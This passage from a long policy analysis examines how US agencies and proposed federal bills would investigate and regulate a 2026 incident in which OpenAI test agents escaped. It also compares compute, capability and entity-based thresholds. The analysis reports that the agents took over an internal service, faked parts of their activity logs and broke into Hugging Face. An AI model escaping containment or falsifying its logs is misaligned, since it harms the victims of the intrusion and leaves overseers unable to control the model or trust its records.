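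The trial judge called this "trickery and deceit" and dismissed the charges. The appeals court reinstated them. The SEC had given each executive a standard form, which told them they could refuse to answer and warned that prosecutors would probably see any answers they gave. The government had no duty to announce the criminal investigation, but it must not "affirmatively mislead" people into thinking that a case is only civil.

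Willkie's *Can SEC/DOJ Cooperation Ever Cross the Line* (2008) describes an earlier, stricter ruling by another trial judge in the Scrushy case. The judge found that the two investigations had effectively merged and that the standard form was no longer enough of a warning. Prosecutors never appealed. In Schroeder's own example of bad faith, immigration officials stretched a citizenship interview from the usual half hour or less to eight hours to help prosecutors. A Texas judge dismissed the resulting charges, but another appeals court reversed that decision in August 2008. This rule is therefore unlikely to help defendants much unless officials actually lie to them.

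### Outbreaks and nuclear material

When an outbreak may be deliberate, health investigators and the FBI work together without waiting for proof of a crime. In a joint handbook for such cases, the FBI and the CDC encourage each side to alert the other early, share findings and plan interviews together. Federal rules on dangerous pathogens (42 C.F.R. 73.19) require a laboratory that discovers a theft or loss to immediately notify both law enforcement and either the CDC or the Agriculture Department.

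Joint interviews would work less well at an AI company than in a disease outbreak, where patients usually have no reason to hide anything from the police. After an attack by an AI agent, the most useful witnesses might be the engineers who dismissed an alert, and they could also be suspects. If an FBI agent were in the room, their lawyers would probably tell them to say nothing.

For nuclear material, the law divides the work by task. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies, inspects them and can fine them or suspend their licences. The Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2271) assigns suspected crimes under the Act to the FBI. After an actual or attempted theft of a dangerous quantity of radioactive material, a licensee must call the local police immediately (10 C.F.R. 37.57). It must then call the NRC as soon as it can without hindering the police, and within four hours.

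This order of calls could suit the theft of a model's weights. Police would start looking for the thief while a regulator worked out what the model could do. However, a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place, so a developer couldn't discover the theft by taking inventory, as a nuclear licensee can. The NRC also knows its licensees and their safeguards before anything goes wrong, and nobody in the federal government has similar oversight of AI developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines security rules in several industries, including nuclear power. It sets out an option that would come closer to the NRC's role, with in-person inspections, government attempts to break into developers' systems and power to suspend operations.

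### The aviation rule after Hugging Face

Suppose that, before July 2026, Congress had created an AI safety board with the NTSB's powers. The Hugging Face case might have gone like this:

1. **Hugging Face reports the intrusion, by July 16.** Somebody has used stolen credentials to break into its servers, which certainly looks like an intentional crime. The Attorney General gives the FBI priority, and the board begins its own inquiry alongside.
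2. **OpenAI identifies its agents, on July 20.** No person appears to have ordered the attack, so the main reason for FBI priority disappears. Section 1131 has no procedure for giving priority back to the board, so an AI version would need one.
3. **The board secures the logs.** OpenAI must preserve them until the board takes custody, and the board makes sure the FBI gets what it needs. Hugging Face's own logs show what the agents did on its side.
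4. **The board questions OpenAI.** It can demand the design of the test environment and the alerts from May, June and early July. OpenAI's engineers help interpret the logs but have no vote on the cause.
5. **The board publishes its report.** Hugging Face can't use the report in a suit for its clean-up costs. California could argue that it can, because it is seeking penalties and court orders, and section 1154 mentions only suits for damages.

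The fourth step would have changed the public record most. OpenAI limited its outside reviewers to one week in July, but a board would have set its own dates.

The analogy with plane crashes is weakest on evidence. Investigators can usually find a crashed plane, and regulations require airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash. An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about why its agents escaped, and largely decides what to record. Investigators could learn from Hugging Face's logs which files the agents opened, but not what OpenAI's staff knew. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, so investigators couldn't take a log at face value even if no one had altered it afterwards. To find out whether the behaviour would happen again, they might need to run the same model on OpenAI's hardware, with OpenAI's help.

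A rule could reduce this problem by requiring developers to send copies of the logs from dangerous tests to an outside custodian while the tests run. The copies would contain trade secrets and possibly working attack methods, so the custodian would need excellent security.

Priority would also resolve fewer conflicts than it does after a plane crash, because it applies only to federal agencies and most of the authorities that acted publicly over Hugging Face were states. Congress faced a similar overlap in highway accidents, and in 2024 it told the NTSB and state agencies to coordinate so that each gets timely access to the information it needs, including for criminal investigations. That wording would be a better model here than a rule that gives the FBI priority over everyone else.

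### The securities rule after Hugging Face

Under the securities approach, the FTC could take the SEC's role. It would open a civil investigation and demand OpenAI's records, which prosecutors could ask to see. Federal law already allows the FTC to share confidential material with other law enforcement agencies that promise to protect it. No agency would have priority, but prosecutors who opened a case could ask a judge to delay any civil suit until they finished.

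OpenAI would keep the original logs and give each agency copies. This is roughly how the present investigations work, and it depends on the company searching its own systems honestly. Destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a crime, but an agency can't notice that a record is missing unless it knows the record existed.

Under *Kordel*, OpenAI couldn't refuse to hand over its logs or internal messages on the grounds that they might incriminate the company. It could withhold confidential legal advice, which might include parts of an internal investigation run by its lawyers. The on-call staff who advised on June 27 that the test didn't need to stop could refuse to testify about that advice if they reasonably feared charges. OpenAI would then have to find someone else to explain the decision from the records. FTC lawyers wouldn't have to disclose a criminal investigation, but they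 couldn't assure those employees that none was possible.

The SEC can check a company's story more easily than the FTC could check an AI developer's, because public companies file regular accounts, and banks, brokers and auditors also hold relevant records. After an attack by an AI agent, the FTC would have the victim's logs and perhaps some from a cloud provider, but little outside evidence about the developer's decisions.

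Securities fraud also usually involves a person who knew that a statement was false, so the SEC and prosecutors can often use much of the same evidence, though prosecutors have to prove more. If nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion, a criminal investigation might produce no charges and still delay the civil case for a year or more. Prosecutors could limit the delay by deciding early whether they have a plausible suspect and, if they don't, telling the FTC and the states to go ahead.

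## How bills in Congress would divide authority

Congress could settle some of these overlaps with a single statute that names a lead regulator and specifies what states may still do. It had not passed one by early December 2026, but several proposals were circulating. All of them would put frontier developers under federal rules and override at least some state AI laws. How each proposal defines the laws it overrides would determine whether California could still bring a case like the one against OpenAI.

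### Preemption and savings clauses

Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when the two conflict. Congress can leave judges to find the conflicts, or it can write an express preemption clause specifying which state laws no longer apply. It can also write a savings clause listing state laws that stay in force.

Compare two invented clauses:

- No state may enforce any law relating to the development of an AI model.
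- No state may enforce any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model. This section does not affect generally applicable laws.

Under the first clause, OpenAI would ask the judge to dismiss California's case because it concerns how the company tested its models, and testing is part of development. Under the second, California would reply that its consumer protection and nuisance laws also apply to shoe companies and paint makers, and it would probably win that argument. Either clause would preempt SB 53.

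The Supreme Court has decided similar disputes both ways. In *Morales v. TWA* (1992), state attorneys general wanted to use ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements. The Court stopped them because Congress had preempted state laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes and services. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Court let smokers sue under Maine's unfair practices law over "light" cigarettes, because Congress had displaced only state requirements "based on smoking and health" and the duty not to deceive customers is more general.

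A savings clause may not protect every state law it seems to cover. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) warned that experts don't agree on what "generally applicable" means for AI. One of his examples is a Tennessee law against copying an artist's voice, which applies to any technology but was passed because of AI. California's nuisance and unfair competition laws should be safer because they are much older than chatbots.

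Judges can also find a conflict despite a savings clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Federal law preserved common-law suits, but the Supreme Court rejected hers because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. If a federal AI regulator approved a way of isolating test agents, a developer could argue that state courts may not treat that method as a nuisance.

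### The proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act on June 4. The 269-page draft covered schools and layoffs as well as safety, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a heavily revised version of the frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23.

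In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

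Anthropic wrote the fourth proposal. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on October 16, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Senate draft (September) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
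|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal supervisor** | CAISI, as a regulator | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Not public | Commerce Department |
| **Power to stop a model** | No emergency power | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Government could block a release; the company could challenge this in court | Government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Who could enforce it** | US attorney general and state attorneys general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | Not public | Federal government, in court |
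| **State laws displaced** | Laws specifically regulating AI model development, for three years | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | State AI laws, extent not public | Some state AI laws; Anthropic is revising the wording |
| **State consumer, nuisance and criminal law** | Survives if generally applicable | Survives if generally applicable and not aimed at AI developers | Not public | Depends on the revised wording |
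| **Where reports go** | CAISI; state attorneys general may opt in | The Under Secretary; state attorneys general may opt in | Not public | Evaluators report imminent risks to Commerce |

Before the November elections, House Democrats were preparing to set up a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, which cited Politico. The committee could question OpenAI's executives under oath but could not fine the company or override a state law, so it would add an investigator without changing anyone else's authority.

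### Whether California could still sue

The Great American AI Act draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* says that the draft would preserve laws of general applicability, common law remedies and laws on the use or deployment of AI. Based on that description, a suit like California's looks fairly safe from preemption.

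The draft's effect on state AI laws is less certain. Bullock (2026) found in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He expected judges to look at what a state law does as well as what it says. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as an indirect way of regulating slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A state law on chatbots for children might be preempted for the same reason if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

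Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. These areas do not include how well a company isolates its test agents. The bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should protect both of California's claims and Arizona's law against computer tampering. State data breach laws should also remain in force.

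OpenAI could still use section 9 to contest parts of a case:

- **Subpoenas.** The first protected area includes disclosure to a state of how a developer manages catastrophic risks. A developer might refuse to hand over its testing policies on that ground. The state would answer that its subpoena power is old and applies to every business, which seems the better reading.
- **Remedies.** Section 9 also covers state "orders". If California won and a judge told OpenAI to report every escaped agent to the state or hire an outside auditor, the company could argue that the order imposes a new duty on an AI developer. An order to disconnect the tests from the internet would be easier to defend.

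The word "new" will also cause trouble because the bill doesn't define it. California could argue that SB 53 isn't new because it has been in force since January. The sponsors plainly mean to displace it, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. But judges start from the words of a statute, and Congress could avoid years of litigation by deleting "new" from the bill.

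The bill would also block state rules for developers it doesn't regulate. Its federal duties apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the bar on state rules protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could not require a smaller developer to report an escaped agent, and the federal government wouldn't require it either. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so this gap would probably grow as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power.

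In exchange, a state attorney general who opted in could enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The state would have to notify the US attorney general, who could join the case. If the US attorney general sued first, states could not bring their own claims under the FRONTIER Act over the same violations. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's claims under the Act until the federal suit ended. A half-hearted federal case could therefore delay a serious state one, but the bill would not pause suits under state consumer protection or nuisance law.

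The FRONTIER Act would give much wider protection to the independent verification organisations it would license to assess the largest developers. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue such an organisation for missing the danger unless wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. The sponsors presumably fear that nobody would do the assessments without this protection, but it would leave victims little recourse against a careless assessor.

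### Incident reports and emergency orders

The House proposals would require more incident reports than California does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not limit reporting to incidents that caused harm. The FRONTIER Act keeps that approach, so developers would have to report losing control of a frontier model, or the theft of its weights, even if nobody got hurt. They would have 72 hours from when they had good reason to believe the incident had happened, compared with 15 days in the June draft.

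The bill's reporting requirement could have made a real difference in OpenAI's case. On July 5, the company's staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if this incident qualified, a report would have been due on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. State attorneys general who had opted in could have received the same report. Someone in Washington would still have had to read it and act within those three days.

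If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours. As under SB 53, this duty would not cover most misuse of hosted models.

The June draft contained no emergency power, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that meets SB 53's casualty or damage thresholds. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning the company first if there was no time. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

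Because the power covers internal use, it could in principle have stopped OpenAI's test, which a European recall could not have done. But Commerce would have needed some basis for expecting a catastrophe, and one hijacked internal service might not have been enough. The bill would also give the Under Secretary the milder option of an extra independent assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident.

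The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls the government used against Anthropic in June might no longer be available for that purpose, although officials could try to give another reason, such as espionage. The FBI could still seize a server as evidence of a crime. This limit would apply only to federal officials, so a state judge could still use nuisance law to order a company to stop a dangerous test.

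Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures but a shorter list of dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. Under the draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they would need a revocable licence. The draft would also require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

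Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, because the draft would replace vague but broad powers with a narrow one. Requiring the government to go to a judge first would protect companies from an arbitrary shutdown, and a court can act within hours in an emergency. But in an attack as short as the Hugging Face intrusion, the government might spend much of that time gathering enough evidence to convince a judge.

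Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft bill put its published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this explanation inadequate because a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic conceded its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

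### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Trump administration has also tried to remove state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Following a December 2025 executive order, the attorney general created a team to challenge these laws in court. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo dated January 9, repeats the president's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

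The task force cannot cancel a law itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Justice Department must sue and persuade a judge to issue an injunction, which can take a long time.

In April, xAI sued to stop a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the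 department did not tell reporters whether the task force was behind the intervention. Colorado has since replaced the law with a less demanding one.

The Colorado argument would not help much against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination. The department could instead claim that California is burdening interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's pork rules in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California's suit against OpenAI is even further from the task force's purpose, because it relies on laws not written for AI.

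### The case for one regulator

Obernolte and Trahan argue that the risks of AI cross state lines and that developers need one set of rules. Bullock opposed the June draft's broad preemption but makes the strongest case for a federal regulator. He thinks serious AI risks may soon require complex rules, and that only the federal government has the staff, money and national security role to write and enforce them. Building expertise takes years, so he wants Congress to start before an emergency.

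He gives auditing as an example. Illinois requires developers to hire outside auditors but gives no agency explicit power to set detailed standards for them. Because developers choose and pay the auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. A federal regulator could license auditors and remove lax ones. It could also demand more than the bare-bones safety framework that he says xAI uses to satisfy SB 53.

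A federal regulator would be better placed to work with the FBI and CISA during an attack, and could see classified evidence that a state office can't. But its performance would depend heavily on a few people. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and decide on emergency orders. Bullock noted that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

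### The case for state enforcement

State officials value their enforcement powers partly because the federal government may not act. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) cites a November 2025 letter to Congress in which a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a ban on state AI laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. He warned that the June draft would turn the current minimum standards into a maximum.

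Opposition comes from both parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release.

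The Hugging Face case somewhat supports the argument about speed, since several states acted publicly weeks before the FTC did. However, those states acted under general laws and didn't need an AI statute. Congress could therefore give one federal office the job of writing safety and reporting rules without slowing the states down, as long as the savings clause clearly protects their subpoenas and lawsuits. The states would lose the ability to write new AI rules when Congress falls behind. Bullock considers this the most serious drawback of the June draft, since states have found it much easier to pass AI laws than Congress has.

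### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. In the Senate, Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, which should strengthen Klobuchar's position in the negotiations.

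WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, partly because campaign groups that favoured safety rules did well. House Democrats can now create their select committee without Republican votes.

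Democrats can't pass a law over President Trump's veto without substantial Republican support, and his administration has spent the year attacking state AI rules. He may well insist on preemption in exchange for signing a bill. Democrats would then have to decide which state laws to give up. The FRONTIER Act's three areas are a narrower starting point for that decision than the June draft or the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025.

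## What this means for rules based on models

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all identify frontier models by the same threshold, 10^26 computing operations in training. The agencies that respond to attacks can act without knowing how much computing power a model's training took. For example, the FBI can look for a hacker, and California can sue OpenAI over its promises. Some critics conclude that legislators should drop model-based rules and leave AI-enabled attacks to the police and the courts.

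### The case for regulating use

Breaking into a computer, defrauding a pensioner and preparing a biological weapon are crimes with or without AI. One view is that police should therefore pursue the people who commit them, and any new rules should govern what people do with AI. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target uses and their impact, and that legislators use technical proxies sparingly. A computing threshold is such a proxy because computing is not itself harmful.

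In April 2024, while California was considering a bill to regulate frontier models, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard compared a model's creator to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, who can't make sure that nobody uses the product to do harm. He warned that if creators were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools (quoted in Willison, 2024). Howard wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications instead, in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure.

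*How should AI be regulated?* recounts a similar argument from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The same electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, so Ng would regulate those products and leave the motor alone. The article also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that "AI safety is not a model property". They doubt that a legal duty to make models safe would stop serious criminals, who can get around the safeguards. The hackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 got around such safeguards.

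These arguments work well when a person chooses to misuse a tool, but much less well when an attack is unprompted. Nobody used OpenAI's agents against Hugging Face in the sense that Howard and Ng have in mind, and an electric motor, unlike those agents, doesn't attack another company while it is being tested. There may be nobody to punish under hacking law, the most obvious use-based rule, because nobody knew about the break-in.

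Some use-based rules apply before anyone does harm, but they mostly burden companies that aren't planning attacks, because criminals such as ransomware gangs would ignore them. Texas legislators considered one such rule, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could affect someone's access to jobs, loans or insurance. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

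### Ten thousand frauds in a day

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later joined the White House's science and technology office, described what could go wrong if governments relied only on use-based rules (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In his example, AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Law enforcement would have to respond to each one, while the model's developer might face no consequence and would have little or no obligation to prevent the next 10,000.

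Ball's 10,000 frauds would be more than three and a half times the number of complaints the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received on an average day in 2025, and about eight times the number it classed as fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints for the year, or about 2,760 a day, including 452,868 classed as fraud, or about 1,240 a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the 2024 total as 859,532, so complaints rose by about 17% in a year.

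The comparison isn't exact because Ball was counting successful frauds, whereas the FBI counts complaints, and many victims never complain. If one victim in ten did, his example would add 1,000 complaints a day. That would raise the number of fraud complaints by about 80%, which would be a serious but conceivable strain.

The FBI recorded 22,364 complaints in 2025 as related to AI, about 61 a day and a small share of the total. Losses came to $893 million, or roughly $40,000 per complaint, nearly double the average of $20,699 for all complaints. Victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI, so the true number of AI-related complaints is probably higher.

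Police can also investigate many frauds together. If a single gang commits all 10,000, investigators need to find only that gang, and a central complaint office can help them notice that the cases are connected. The FBI says that one operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. But Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* (2025) reported that AI lets criminals reach millions of people at once, while local agencies have the training and money to investigate only one case at a time.

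Ball's claim about the developer is partly right. If the developer had promised customers safeguards that it didn't have, a state attorney general could sue it for deception. But neither federal fraud law nor SB 53 clearly obliges a developer to look for fraud by its customers. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretences if a model commits it without meaningful human oversight and causes over $1 billion in losses. At the FBI's average, losses from 10,000 frauds a day would pass $1 billion on the fifth day. However, the losses must come from a single incident, and the developer would argue that these were 50,000 separate incidents.

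For hosted models, the developer is often in the best position to stop such frauds, because it can see the same pattern across many accounts and close them all. Ball would encourage this without a government regulator. Developers could opt in to certification by government-authorised private bodies, and in return victims could not sue them in tort for their customers' misuse. This arrangement is attractive for developers but perhaps less so for victims. It also wouldn't fit the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve misuse by a customer.

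### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier rules should apply to large developers, whatever models they build. Its sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. The figure is only an illustration, and the paper takes no position on how strict the duties should be.

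Part of their case is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better with more computing power at that stage. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing compute threshold counts training compute and none imposes a duty based on the computing power a model uses afterwards. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face at once, but running 700 agents instead of one would not have changed whether a model met any of these thresholds.

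The figure is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power it used to generate training data, and whether it should count computing power twice when a training run fails and has to restart. If two states answered differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one and not in the other. A company just below the threshold would have a reason to choose the most convenient method of counting.

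Their strongest argument concerns dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might fail to vet a new employee who sabotages its safety systems, let a rival government steal a secret training method, or run two models together that are dangerous only in combination. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank. Drugs seldom change in that way after they leave the factory, so regulators can sensibly approve them one by one.

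The events before the Hugging Face attack look more like a failure within a bank than a defect in a drug. OpenAI kept testing despite the warnings in May and June, and an inspector who examined only the model's abilities could have missed those warnings. An entity-based rule could require a company to investigate such warnings and pause testing until it understood them, whichever model was involved.

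Companies could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as they already do in banking and labour law, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They are less confident about dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. They say an entity-based rule would still be necessary if such models became common, but it might not be adequate, and they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest.

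The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 reportedly cost only about $6 million to train, although CSIS notes that the full cost of the work leading to it seems to have been much higher. A $1 billion threshold would miss a company that could build a dangerous model for a small fraction of that amount.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best case for keeping the computing figure. They agree that it is a crude proxy for risk, and would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of those models would then decide which precautions each one needs. The first step requires something easy to measure early, and developers know how much computing power they will use before training starts, whereas test results and user numbers come much later.

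Only very large training runs reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. One Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching the threshold would take around 10,000 of these chips running at that speed for a year. Newer chips are faster, but a university department or a criminal gang still couldn't do this by accident. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is small because only a few companies can manage such training runs, and only once or twice a year.

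That will change if the threshold stays where it is. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. More efficient methods will also let developers build equally capable models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^25 operations could thus perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. At the upper end of that range, it would match models above the threshold but legally remain below it.

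Regulators also have to rely on developers to report how much computing power they used. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that outsiders, such as cloud providers, could verify this figure. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it examined had set up an independent way to do this. Developers rarely publish the figure, so outside estimates may miss some models. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, according to CSIS. That list may well have been too short, but if it were complete, SB 53's heaviest duties would not have applied to Anthropic or Google.

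Maldonado would replace the number with a definition based on dangerous capabilities and have CAISI keep it up to date. This is closer to what legislators care about. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training and testing it, when it may already be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a worrying test result brings legal duties, companies have a reason not to run the test.

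Heim and Koessler's arrangement mostly avoids that problem, because crossing the computing threshold would require the company to test. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found "a clear lack of consensus" in the literature on thresholds and suggested studying hybrids that combine compute with test results. On balance, a computing threshold seems good enough for choosing which companies to examine, but too crude for deciding what those companies must do.

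### When each rule applies

The table compares the rules for each kind of attack. A rule "applies" here if a domestic authority can enforce it against a person or company within its reach. The use-based column refers to ordinary laws against hacking and fraud.

| | Compute threshold (10^26 operations) | Capability threshold | Entity-based rule ($1 billion a year on AI research) | Use-based rule |
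|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse of a hosted model** | Before harm if the model is above the threshold; otherwise never | Before harm if tests have revealed the ability | Before harm if the developer spends enough; otherwise never | After harm, or after a failed attempt |
| **Unprompted attack by an agent** | Before harm if the rule covers internal models; otherwise never | Before harm if an earlier test revealed the ability; after harm if the agent escapes during that test | Before harm, whatever the size of the model, if the developer spends enough | After harm in a civil case; perhaps never in a criminal one |
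| **Attack with a model out of reach** | Before release or theft for a domestic model; never for a foreign one | Before release or theft for a domestic model; never for a foreign one | Before release or theft for a large domestic developer's model; never for a foreign one | After harm, if police can find the attacker |

A capability threshold can take effect too late to prevent an unprompted attack, because the attack may happen during the test that measures capability. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when the agents broke out. Its earlier models had already done well on such tests, so a threshold might still have applied in time. A less experienced developer wouldn't have had that warning.

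The computing and spending thresholds give different results mainly for unusual companies. Suppose one developer spends $3 billion a year on research but trains only efficient models, none with more than 5 × 10^25 operations. A second, with $200 million in revenue and research costs of $400 million, trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The spending rule covers only the first company, and the computing rule covers only the second. SB 53's heaviest duties would apply to neither, because they require both a large model and revenue above $500 million. A law that applied to any company meeting either test would cover both, but it would also regulate more firms.

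### SB 1047 and its regulator

California tried a stronger model-based law in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train. Legislators added the cost requirement so that the bill wouldn't cover small developers as computing became cheaper. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more, and data centre operators would have had to check the identity of customers who could train such models.

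Early versions of the bill would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, in the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have certified their compliance and reported safety incidents to the division. In August 2024, after objections from companies including Anthropic, legislators removed it. They left a board to update the thresholds and had developers send incident reports to the attorney general, who could also sue those developers.

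Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That is a better reason to watch small models too than to leave the large ones alone. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold.

California therefore put the threshold into law without creating the regulator. Heim and Koessler's approach needs someone to take a closer look at the models the threshold identifies, but SB 53 gives no office the staff or power to test them. Ball would be sceptical of giving that job to a government agency. He expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups that AI might displace to lobby a central regulator for rules that slow AI down, and he points out that Congress has long underfunded the office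 that enforces export controls on AI chips. Still, even an underfunded regulator might have questioned OpenAI in June, when nobody did.

### Covering models in testing

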